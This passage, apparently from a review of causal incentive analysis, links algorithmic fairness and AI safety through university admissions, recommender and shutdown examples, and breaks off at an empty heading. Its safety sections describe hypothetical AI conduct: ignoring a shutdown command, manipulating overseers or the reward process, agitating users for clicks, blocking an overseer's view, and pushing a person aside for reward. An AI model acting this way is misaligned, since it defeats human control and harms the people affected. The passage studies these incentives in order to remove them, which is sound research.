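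A variable can also have value of information when the agent cannot observe it. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an app that uses a step counter to recommend how much a person should eat. It would be useful for the app to know how active the person is, but it can only infer this from the steps. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the steps alone would add nothing. When an unobserved variable has value of information, a system may therefore try to infer it, which matters if the variable is race or health.

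For the next test, we first delete every arrow into the decision from an observation that fails the test for value of information. The result is the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. In the university example, we delete the arrow from gender to the predicted grade and keep the one from school. Everitt and colleagues proved that at least one optimal policy uses only the remaining observations, so the agent can do just as well without the deleted arrows.

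### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to a variable if intervening on it would change the decision in at least one case. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

The university's predictor has a response incentive on race. With these probabilities, its only optimal policy is to predict high grades for applicants from good schools and low grades for the rest. For the 40% of applicants who attend a good school only if they are in group A, changing their race would change their school and therefore the prediction. Race still has no value of information here, meaning that the predictor would gain nothing if the university told it an applicant's race.

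A variable passes the graphical test if the minimal reduction has a path that follows the arrows from the variable to the decision. Race passes because of the path race → school → predicted grade. Gender fails because we have deleted its only arrow.

An intervention affects only what lies downstream of it, so it can change the decision only by changing something the agent observes. If it changes only observations that cannot help the agent, an optimal policy can ignore them, and the decision stays the same. Where a path does lead to a helpful observation, Everitt and colleagues showed how to choose rules for the model that force every optimal policy to respond. In a simple version, the agent earns utility by matching a hidden coin toss, and the variable controls whether the agent receives information about the toss. Blocking that information forces the agent's decisions to change.

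A response incentive exists only if every optimal policy responds to the variable, so an optimal predictor can be unfair without one. Suppose applicants from other schools had exactly a 0.5 chance of a high grade. A predictor could then forecast high grades for the men from those schools and low grades for the women, and no other predictor would be more accurate. There would be no response incentive on gender, because other optimal policies ignore it. But developers who checked only accuracy would have no reason to reject the sexist predictor. Without a response incentive, a fair system can do the job equally well, but training won't necessarily produce it.

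### When every optimal policy is unfair

Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about a person would be the same if their sensitive attribute were different. To state this formally, let D be the decision, A the sensitive attribute and o everything the system observes about the person. D(a′) is the decision that the same policy would make about that person if we set A to a′. A policy is counterfactually fair if

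P(D(a′) = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every pair of values a and a′, and every o that can occur together with a.

The university's best policy fails this requirement. The predictor always forecasts a high grade for applicants in group A who went to a good school, so the right-hand side is 1 when d is a high grade. If these applicants had been in group B, only 43% of them would have gone to a good school, so the left-hand side is 0.43.

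Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive.

Suppose first that the attribute has no response incentive. Then at least one optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes. For that policy, the two sides of the equation are always equal, so the policy is both optimal and fair.

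Now suppose that some optimal policy is fair. It might still respond to the attribute if it makes random choices. For example, a predictor could toss a coin for each applicant, with heads meaning "high" for good schools and "low" for others, and tails meaning the reverse. Every applicant would have a 50% chance of a high prediction, but switching an applicant between the two kinds of school would reverse their prediction for the same toss. We can replace such a policy with one that makes no random choices. In each situation, the new policy takes whichever of the old policy's possible options comes first on a fixed list. It is still optimal, because an optimal policy takes only the best options. Since the old policy is fair, its possible options are the same before and after the attribute changes, so the new policy makes the same decision both times. The attribute therefore has no response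 incentive.

The theorem adds to an earlier result by Kusner and colleagues that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if the sensitive attribute is one of its direct or indirect causes. In the university example, both race and gender meet this condition, since the university gives the applicant's gender to the predictor. A badly trained predictor could therefore discriminate on either. But the task itself pushes the predictor towards unfairness only on race, because only race has a response incentive.

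*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) compares incentive analysis with an ordinary fairness audit. An audit measures whether one finished model is unfair, while incentive analysis shows whether the training procedure favours unfair models. If it does, more data or longer training will not solve the problem, because a better predictor would still be unfair. The developers have to change what the system observes, what it is rewarded for, or which policies they allow.

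Everitt and colleagues point out that one can apply the same approach to any definition of fairness by checking whether all optimal policies violate it. The university's only optimal policy violates demographic parity, because it predicts high grades for 70% of group A and 30% of group B. It also violates equalised odds, because it identifies 86% of the applicants who will get high grades in group A but 53% in group B. It does satisfy predictive parity, since 80% of the applicants with a high prediction get a high grade in both groups. The task therefore creates an incentive for unfairness under three of these definitions but not the fourth.

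### What it costs to remove the incentive

The university can remove the response incentive on race by hiding applicants' schools from the predictor. The table shows the best policy for each set of observations.

| What the predictor observes | Best policy | Accuracy | Does race affect predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | High grade for good schools, low for others | 0.75 | Yes, through school |
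| School and race | The same | 0.75 | Yes, through school |
| Race | High grade for group A, low for group B | 0.60 | Yes, directly |
| Neither | High grade for everyone | 0.55 | No |

Hiding the school lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.55, or 200 more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants. The new predictor forecasts the same grade for everyone, so it no longer helps the university choose between applicants. It treats the groups identically, but its forecasts are correct for 65% of group A and only 45% of group B.

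In this example, a predictor that sees only the school cannot use it and be counterfactually fair, even if it adds randomness. Let p be the probability of a high prediction for someone from a good school and q the probability for anyone else. For applicants in group A from good schools, counterfactual fairness requires p = (3/7)p + (4/7)q, because if they had been in group B, 3 in 7 of them would still have gone to a good school and 4 in 7 would not. This holds only if p = q, so the predictor has to ignore the school, and its accuracy cannot be higher than 0.55.

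Hiding the school also gives race a value of information it did not have before. A predictor that sees neither school nor race could raise its accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60 by learning the applicant's race. If the university later added home addresses that correlated with race, the predictor would have an incentive to use them as a substitute. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system can gain access to a sensitive attribute through such unexpected correlations, and they suggest checking the value of information to find the danger early.

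Whether the university should accept this tradeoff depends on whether using an applicant's school is unfair. One could argue that good schools prepare students better and that the university is entitled to take this into account. One could also argue that doing so passes on an injustice in who gets to attend good schools. Counterfactual fairness fits the second view, because it counts race's influence on the decision along every causal path. Path-specific methods allow some paths and forbid others.

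Value of information can help tell the two cases apart. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues consider universities where women apply more often than men to the most competitive departments, as happened at Berkeley in the 1970s. One imaginary university uses an applicant's choice of department only to fill each department with the right number of students. Another wants fewer women, and uses the department as a proxy for gender. Gender affects admission by the same route at both universities. But only the second would gain from knowing an applicant's gender, so only there can gender have value of information. To apply this test, one has to know the university's aims. Outsiders may not know these, but developers know what they are training a system to maximise.

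### Instrumental control incentives

The tests so far concern what affects a decision. The recommender example concerns what the decision affects. Its diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of the user → post
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- post → influenced opinions → clicks
- post → clicks

The algorithm uses a model of the user's opinions to choose a post. The post affects clicks directly, because some posts are more interesting than others, and indirectly, because it can change the user's opinions. In this example, the algorithm chooses between a plain post, which leaves opinions unchanged, and an inflaming post, which agitates the user.

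| Post | Expected clicks if opinions stayed as they were | Expected clicks after the post's effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inflaming | 0.4 | 0.7 |

An algorithm that maximises clicks will show the inflaming post, which gets 0.7 clicks to the plain post's 0.5. It gets more clicks because it agitates the user, not because the user finds it more interesting. If the user's opinions stayed the same, it would get 0.1 fewer clicks than the plain post, but agitating the user adds 0.3.

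An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is one way its decision affects its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues make this precise in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects the world in every other way. The agent has the incentive if changing the first copy would change its expected utility.

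In symbols, let U be the utility, X the variable and X(d) the value that X would take if the decision were d. U(X(d)) is then the utility when X takes that value but the agent's real decision stays the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d makes

E(U(X(d)) | o) ≠ E(U | o)

where E is the expected value and o is what the agent observes. In the recommender example, the optimal policy is to show the inflaming post, so E(U | o) is 0.7. Now let the user's opinions be what they would have been after the plain post, while the user still sees the inflaming one. Expected clicks fall to 0.4. The two values differ, so the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

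The graphical test is whether a directed path leads from the decision to the variable and on to a utility. The two expected values must be equal if the decision cannot affect the variable or the variable cannot affect a utility. For any graph with such a path, Everitt and colleagues built a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it. The agent receives a utility of 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0. If the variable instead takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the utility falls from 1 to 0, so the incentive exists.

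An agent can stand to gain from controlling something it has no power to influence. The algorithm might get more clicks if it could set the user's *original* opinions, so those opinions have what decision analysts call value of control. But the algorithm chooses the post too late to affect them, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them.

The same definition covers one of the main worries about highly capable systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that such a system might manipulate its human overseer, or the process that calculates its reward, to score higher. Everitt and colleagues describe this as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour or on the reward process. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists addressing reward tampering among the uses of these causal models, along with preventing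 classifiers from using proxies for protected categories and stopping recommenders from polarising their users.

### Rewarding clicks from the user's original opinions

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive to manipulate users by changing the reward. A separate model predicts how many clicks each post would get from the user with their original opinions, and the algorithm earns a reward for these predicted clicks instead of the real ones. The new diagram has these arrows:

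- original opinions → model of the user → post
- model of the user → predicted clicks
- post → predicted clicks
- post → influenced opinions
- original opinions → influenced opinions

The utility is now predicted clicks. The post can still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the utility, so the algorithm no longer has an instrumental control incentive on them. If the predictions are accurate, the plain post scores 0.5 and the inflaming post 0.4, and the algorithm shows the plain one. As a result, the website gets fewer real clicks, 0.5 per post instead of 0.7. The algorithm still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user will like.

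This solution depends on how the developers train the model that predicts clicks. If the model learned from users who were already agitated, it might predict 0.7 clicks for the inflaming post, and the algorithm would keep showing that post. The developers' diagram would then be wrong to show no incentive to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would receive if the website offered it on its own, so that the predictions don't include the effects of earlier posts.

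Even with perfect predictions, the algorithm could still agitate users as a side effect. Suppose a different inflaming post would get 0.6 clicks from the user even if their opinions stayed the same. The algorithm would choose it over the plain post and the user would become agitated, although the agitation would add nothing to the reward. Instrumental control incentives are deliberately defined to exclude such side effects. Carey therefore defines a broader *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence increases the agent's reward.

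The remedies in the two examples are similar. The university cuts the route from race to the decision, and the website cuts the route from the user's changed opinions to the reward. Each remedy lowers the system's score on its original measure. The university wanted correct predictions, so the lower accuracy is a real loss. But the clicks that the website loses came from agitating people, and its designers may never have wanted them.

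### Why the same incentive can be a fault or a safeguard

The same definition and graphical test apply to a response incentive on race and to one on a shutdown request. In both cases, a path leads from the variable to the decision, and every optimal policy uses it. Whether the incentive is a fault or a safeguard depends on what people want. A university should not treat applicants differently because of their race, but a machine should behave differently when someone tells it to stop.

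Fairness problems usually involve a response incentive that shouldn't exist, while control problems often involve the lack of one that should. Suppose a robot earns a reward only for delivering coffee, and can carry on after someone tells it to stop. If it stops, it can't deliver the coffee. As Russell puts it, in a line that Carey and colleagues quote, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The command provides no information that would help the robot deliver the coffee, so the arrow from the command to the robot's decision disappears in the minimal reduction. This means the robot can ignore the command and still have an optimal policy.

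The designers could create the missing incentive by changing the reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering coffee if nobody tells it to stop. If someone does, it earns 0.5 for stopping and nothing for carrying on. Every optimal policy now stops when told to. But the robot earns more when nobody gives the command, so it would gain by blocking the overseer's view of a spill if it could. Along with the response incentive the designers wanted, it would then have an unwanted instrumental control incentive to influence whether the command is given.

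A response incentive is also weaker than obedience. It requires only that the decision changes, so a robot that sped up when told to stop would satisfy the definition. Carey and colleagues therefore define obedience separately, as shutting down whenever the human gives the command. They add two more conditions. The human must be vigilant, giving the command whenever they would be better off with the system shut down, and the system must be cautious, so that shutting it down does not leave the human worse off than a baseline of zero. These three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero.

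The table applies the shared terms to the examples. The judgements in the last column come from outside the framework.

| Variable | Incentive | Do people usually want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | Response | No |
| Applicant's school | Response | Disputed |
| User's original opinions | Response | Yes, because it makes recommendations personal |
| Shutdown command | Response | Yes, if the response is to shut down |
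| Shutdown command | Instrumental control | No |
| User's influenced opinions | Instrumental control | No |
| Predicted clicks | Instrumental control | Yes |

Neither kind of incentive is good or bad in itself. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this type of analysis "descriptive" because it identifies an agent's incentives in a given causal graph. Someone still has to decide which variables a system should respond to and which it should leave alone. Two people could agree on every arrow and probability in the university's diagram and still disagree about whether the predictor is fair.

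## Can causal methods remove unfair and unsafe incentives?

Causal methods can remove an incentive to discriminate by a particular route, or to manipulate a particular part of the world, if the designers know what causes what. They do not guarantee fairness or safety, because bias can reach a decision by another route, and an agent can do harm as a side effect. The methods in both fields rely on *path-specific effects*, which are the parts of a cause's effect that travel along chosen routes in a causal graph.

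*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to calculate one in two passes. The first pass sets the cause to a baseline value and calculates every other variable. The second pass changes the cause and recalculates the other variables, keeping the hidden factors the same. In this pass, a variable uses the new value of a direct cause only if the arrow between them lies on a chosen path. Otherwise, it uses that cause's value from the first pass.

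### Two effects of gender at Berkeley

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Each department chose its own students. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest:

| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted |
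|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but the six together admitted 44.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women applied to those two.

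Gender could affect admission directly (gender → admission) or through the choice of department (gender → department → admission). To isolate the direct effect, imagine applicants who choose departments as the men did but whom each department admits at its rate for women. In symbols, with Y for admission and D for department, the direct effect of being a woman is

E(Y(woman, D(man))) − E(Y(man))

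We can estimate this by combining one gender's admission rates with the other's choice of departments:

| | Men's choice of departments | Women's choice of departments |
|---|---|---|
| Men's admission rates | 44.5% | about 30% |
| Women's admission rates | about 51.5% | 30.4% |

With men as the baseline, the direct effect of being a woman is about +7 percentage points, and the effect through choice of department is about −14. These don't add up to the observed gap of −14 points because the direct effect depends on where people apply. Women's largest advantage was in department A, which drew 31% of the men but 6% of the women. If everyone had chosen departments as the women did, the direct effect would have been close to zero.

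These estimates assume that nothing else influences both where people apply and whether they get in. If the few women who applied to department A were exceptionally well qualified, for example, its higher admission rate for women could hide discrimination against them. The figures also don't show that gender's indirect effect on admission, through choice of department, was fair. Some women may have avoided certain departments because those departments treated women badly.

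### Making decisions fair along chosen paths

A designer who accepts the route through department but rejects the direct one can use *path-specific counterfactual fairness*. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute differed only along the unfair paths. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness if every path counts as unfair.

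Chiappa and Gillam do this by correcting the information that the attribute has distorted. Suppose women score 5 points lower than equally able men on a badly worded test, and one woman scores 72. Their method would replace her score with 77, the score she would have had as a man, and base the prediction on that. An earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser averages over all the scores she might have had, which discards the evidence of how she did compared with other applicants.

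Chiappa and Gillam tested the correction on Berkeley data that they had altered so that departments discriminated directly against women. A model that used both gender and department predicted 71.6% of the altered decisions correctly, and one that used only department predicted 67.9%. Their method predicted 67.1%, so it lost little of the legitimate information. The first model's higher accuracy is not a reason to prefer it, because it came from reproducing the discrimination.

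A second test was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, without the direct effect of sex or its effect through marital status. Ordinary prediction was about 82% accurate, while Nabi and Shpitser's method was 72% accurate. The correction method reached about 80%, but its accuracy fell to 74% with longer training, which was no better than a model that ignores its inputs.

Someone still has to decide which causal paths are unfair. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) gives the example of a black high-school student with a grade average of 3.7 who does not get a callback. If racism lowered the student's grades, the right comparison is with a white student whose average is higher than 3.7. Auditors who disagree about which influences on grades are unfair would compare the student with different people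 and might reach opposite verdicts.

### Learning policies in a "fair world"

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, extend this approach from predictions to actions. Their example is a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide after each call whether to send a caseworker. Race should not affect that decision directly, though it may be acceptable for race to affect it through behaviour that predicts abuse. Race should also not affect whether the authorities take a child away, either directly or through the hotline's decision. The method has four steps:

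1. Choose the forbidden paths and estimate the effect of race along them.
2. Find the probability distribution closest to the real data in which these effects are zero. Nabi and colleagues call this a "fair world".
3. Find the policy with the best expected outcome in the fair world.
4. When a new call comes in, ignore the family's recorded race and the recorded factors that race influences. Average over the values these could have in the fair world, or draw values from it at random.

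Nabi and colleagues proved that the forbidden effects remain zero in the fair world no matter which policy the hotline adopts or how its actions affect the children. The proof assumes that the causal graph and the statistical models are correct. The fourth step also has a serious drawback, because the factors it ignores may include the behaviour that predicts abuse.

In a simulation with two rounds of decisions, the fairness constraints lowered the average outcome from 7.2 to 6.1 with one learning method and from 7.6 to 6.3 with another. Both fair policies still did better than the decisions in the original data, which produced an average outcome of 4.8.

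Nabi and colleagues also applied the method to 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data, treating a high risk score as a decision to jail someone before trial. For most settings, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in jailing but did not close it, partly because it allowed race to affect decisions through previous convictions. The number of people jailed depended heavily on how bad releasing someone who reoffends was judged to be, compared with jailing someone. When it was judged more than three times as bad, even the fair policy jailed more people than the original scores did.

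*Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) objects that this approach needs complex counterfactual calculations and depends on imagining a change in a person's sensitive attribute. It proposes starting instead from the actions a decision-maker can take.

### Objectives that create unfairness

A model can be unfair even if the outcomes it learns to predict are fair. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) calls this *introduced unfairness* and measures it by comparing the gap between groups in a model's predictions with the gap in the training labels.

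One reason a model's predictions can differ more between groups than the real outcomes do is the objective it is trained on. In an invented example, 80% of male job applicants have a maths degree and 20% have a statistics degree, and for women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass the hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men's pass rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher than women's. A model rewarded for the number of correct pass-or-fail predictions will predict that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails, so it will predict a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points. A model trained to predict the probability of passing with the least squared error will give mathematicians 51% and statisticians 49%, so its average predictions for men and women will differ by only 1.2 points.

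Changing the objective is not always enough. In another example, men and women do equally well in a final music exam, and a model predicts their results from an earlier test. All musically able men pass this test, but only 90% of equally able women do. Even with a squared-error objective, the model predicts results about 4 points lower for women on average.

Giving the model each person's gender removes the gap, because the model can then learn that failing the earlier test is weaker evidence against a woman. Ashurst and colleagues proved more generally that an objective that rewards accurate probabilities creates no incentive to make the gap between groups larger than it is in the labels, provided the model has the sensitive attribute as an input.

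The remedy raises the prediction for women who fail the music test from 0.10 to 0.14, but it slightly lowers the prediction for women who pass, from 0.905 to 0.903, and some of them might reasonably object. If a college then admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5, it will admit exactly those who passed the biased test, and the gap will return.

Ashurst and colleagues also describe a danger in blocking only the unfair paths. Suppose reviewers consider maths and statistics degrees equally good and score both at 5, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model given only the degree will learn to score mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4. The path from gender through degree to the score looks legitimate, but it now transmits the effect of the reviewers' sexism. An auditor should therefore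 check whether an apparently fair path has a larger effect on the model's predictions than it had on the original labels.

### Ignoring delicate parts of the world

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use path-specific effects to control what an agent tries to influence. They call part of the world *delicate* if designers cannot easily specify a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a company to decide what those beliefs should be. The system that calculates the agent's reward can also be delicate, because an agent that altered it could switch off any penalty for doing so.

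The designers train the agent to maximise a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. Let a be the action, d a default action, Z the delicate state and U the reward. Apart from a constant, the objective is

U(a, Z(d))

This is the reward the action would earn if the delicate state developed as it would after the default action. The agent cannot raise this reward by changing Z, so it has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

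The designers need an estimate of Z(d) that does not depend on the agent's action. They can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, use a rule for how the state normally changes, or keep the state at its present value. The earlier proposal to reward a recommender for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions keeps the state fixed.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent can take the long path, try the short one, or push the person into the water.

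| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Earns 1 and finishes | Earns 1 and finishes |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and finishes |
| Barge | Earns 0 and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person had stayed on the path, so the short way earns nothing even after a push. It therefore takes the long way and earns 1. The lower reward is intended, because the original reward ignored the person's welfare.

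A penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked, since barging would then earn −1 overall. The method is meant for cases where designers can't write such a penalty, as with political beliefs.

The modified agent still reacts to the delicate state. In a version where it acted at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43, but was only 0.9 with the penalty for barging included. The new objective gives the agent no reason to push the person or to avoid doing so by accident.

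### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommender earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became more interested in the kinds of article they saw. Training lasted 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. They ran the experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

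In this simulation, an ordinary recommender can do better by making users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as a legitimate aim, since a website may try to win it through good service. They compared recommenders using scores calculated as if the recommendations had not changed users' preferences.

All three ways of estimating the default state slowed preference drift by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and no noticeable effect on loyalty. They added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

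The remaining drift came from the rules of the simulation, in which people grow to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics and so strengthens those preferences, even if it is not rewarded for doing so. The experiment is good evidence that the method can remove one source of drift. But real users may behave differently, so it does not show how much drift would remain on a real website.

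Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that the agent's other behaviour is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because they withstand many competing influences. But if the articles that most interest a user are also radicalising, a recommender could radicalise that user without any incentive to do so. One such case would show that a system is unstable, but proving stability is an unsolved problem.

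### What experiments cannot identify

Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate, because they depend on an effect that experiments often cannot measure. Suppose a website compares a new video with its default video, and half of users finish each one. Finishing a video makes people more interested in its subject, and people click on a related link only if they have finished the video and become more interested. The website treats interest as delicate.

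To score the new video, the designers need to know how many people would click if they watched the new video but had the level of interest that the default video would have given them. If the same half of users would finish either video, the answer is 50%. If the half who would finish the new video are the half who would not finish the default one, the answer is zero. An experiment could not distinguish these cases, because each user starts with only one of the videos and 50% would finish each video in both cases.

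The difficulty arises because finishing the video affects clicks by two routes, one that counts (finishing → clicks) and one that does not (finishing → interest → clicks). The designers therefore need to know what the same person would do after each video. The same difficulty often arises when an agent acts over several steps, because the ordinary consequences of one action can later affect the delicate state.

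Designers can avoid the problem by showing both videos to the same simulated user, but the answer is then only as accurate as the simulation. They can also use the data to calculate limits on the effect, which in this example are zero and 50%. *PC-Fairness* (2019) develops a general way to calculate such limits for fairness, where the same problem occurs.

Even if the estimate of the delicate state is wrong, the agent cannot improve its score by manipulating the real state, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. But a wrong estimate may cause the agent to misjudge which actions are useful and so perform badly.

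### Paths into a decision and paths out of it

Fairness methods usually block paths into a decision, while path-specific objectives block paths out of one.

| | Fairness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| What designers must choose | Which effects of a sensitive attribute are unfair | Which parts of the world are delicate |
| Blocked path | Attribute → decision, along unfair routes | Decision → delicate state → reward |
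| Baseline | Another value of the attribute | A default action |
| Example | Gender's direct effect on admission | Earning more by barging someone into a river |
| Remaining danger | Bias moves to a path that looks fair | The agent does harm as a side effect |

The hotline method does both, because one of the causal paths it forbids runs from race, through the decision to send a caseworker, to the separation of a family.

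Blocking a causal path also has different effects in fairness and safety. If an admissions model stops responding to gender along an unfair path, it no longer discriminates against applicants in that way. In safety, a path-specific objective blocks the path only when the agent's reward is calculated. Recommendations still influence users, and an agent can still harm a person in its way.

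## How much of fairness and safety can a causal framework cover?

Researchers can use a causal framework to state many fairness and safety problems in the same terms, but the framework alone solves few of them. It works best where people know what causes what and agree on which effects are wrong. It is harder to apply to race and gender, which some scholars do not regard as causes in the required sense, and to language models, which may not pursue the goals that researchers assign to them in a causal diagram.

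### The case for causality

Everitt, Hammond and colleagues make the broadest claim, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members developed much of the incentive analysis described above. They argue that the main concepts in both fields are causal. In their account, a system is an agent if its goals cause its behaviour, and its intentions are its reasons for acting, which are a kind of cause. Harm, manipulation and deception concern how someone influenced a person's well-being, actions or beliefs, and fairness concerns how a decision responds to characteristics such as race.

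The same argument extends to reliability when conditions change. A 2024 paper by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent needs a causal model to generalise robustly. The medical model trained on one brand of scanner, for example, might still work on another if it had learned what the disease does to tissue.

In *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) hope to use causality to reduce conflicts between fairness, privacy, robustness, accuracy and explainability. Developers often protect privacy by adding random noise to people's records, which makes a model less accurate. If they alter age and education separately, they may create a record of a five-year-old with a degree. A causal graph shows which facts to alter together, so the data stay more useful.

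Their example for fairness and accuracy is COMPAS. A model that corrected for heavier policing of black neighbourhoods could be both fairer and more accurate at predicting actual reoffending. But nobody records actual reoffending, so the model might look less accurate when tested against arrests.

Binkyte and colleagues concede that some conflicts have no solution, but say that causal methods can at least measure what would be lost with each choice. The successes they cite mostly concern two goals at a time. Their five goals also leave out human control, so even reconciling all five would unify only part of fairness and safety.

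### A shared definition of harm

Both fields try to prevent harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving no treatment. In the paper's example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

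| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

The two treatments have the same survival rate, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills a patient who would have lived. In symbols, suppose action a leads to outcome y for a person with characteristics x. The harm is

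h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where ā is the default action, U is the person's utility, and the sum covers every outcome y* that the default action could have had. Taking the maximum with zero stops benefits to some patients from cancelling out harm to others. An agent can then maximise U − λh, where λ is the extra weight it gives to harm. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

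Richens and colleagues proved that an objective based only on actions and outcomes cannot reliably avoid harm. Suppose conditions change so that treatment 1 now kills people who would otherwise have lived and treatment 2 does not, while the survival rates stay the same. Each treatment's score under the objective is unchanged, so an agent that retrains in the new conditions will still prefer the same treatment as before. The proof covers almost any objective of this kind, but it shows only that a harmful change is possible, not that one is likely.

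The definition is hard to apply for the same reason. A clinical trial shows how many people survive with and without a treatment, but not which patients would have survived either way. Survival rates alone show only that the proportion of patients harmed cannot exceed the death rate with treatment or the survival rate without it. This limit is 20 in 100 for both treatments, so doctors could not distinguish the safe one from the dangerous one using a trial without also knowing how the drugs work.

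Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a model of the drug aripiprazole based on trial data. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose reduced harm by 90% but the average effect by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

Harm differs from unfairness, since a harmful policy can apply to everyone equally, and a discriminatory refusal can wrong someone without harming them. Richens and colleagues suggest measuring both, to find out whether a decision was unfair and whether the unfairness harmed anyone.

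Whether an algorithm harmed someone can depend on the default action it is compared with. The hospital algorithm harmed many of the sick patients it passed over if the default is to choose patients by illness, but none of them if the default is to have no care programme. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead compares the outcome with a default level of utility. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, so researchers who agree on causal models still disagree about how to define harm.

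### What incentive analysis assumes

Incentive analysis can rule out an incentive only if the diagram includes every relevant arrow, because a missing arrow can hide a real danger. Unnecessary arrows may cause false alarms. Binkyte and colleagues note that experts' graphs can be subjective, and that algorithms for finding causes in data are sensitive to noise and rely on strong assumptions.

Even a correct diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the earlier recommender example, the inflaming post earned 0.7 clicks and the plain post earned 0.5. If the inflaming post had earned only 0.501, the diagram would be identical. The algorithm would still have an incentive to agitate people, but it might be too weak to ever affect training. In a complicated system, where most things affect each other, the graphical test may flag so many possible incentives that designers cannot tell which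 ones matter.

The analysis also assumes that the system follows an optimal policy. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. This differs from ordinary performance, because a model can fail at a task it has the skills to complete. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. Newer models may come closer to an optimal policy, but a model that falls short of one could ignore a dangerous incentive, or discriminate where it has no incentive to.

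### Attempts with language models

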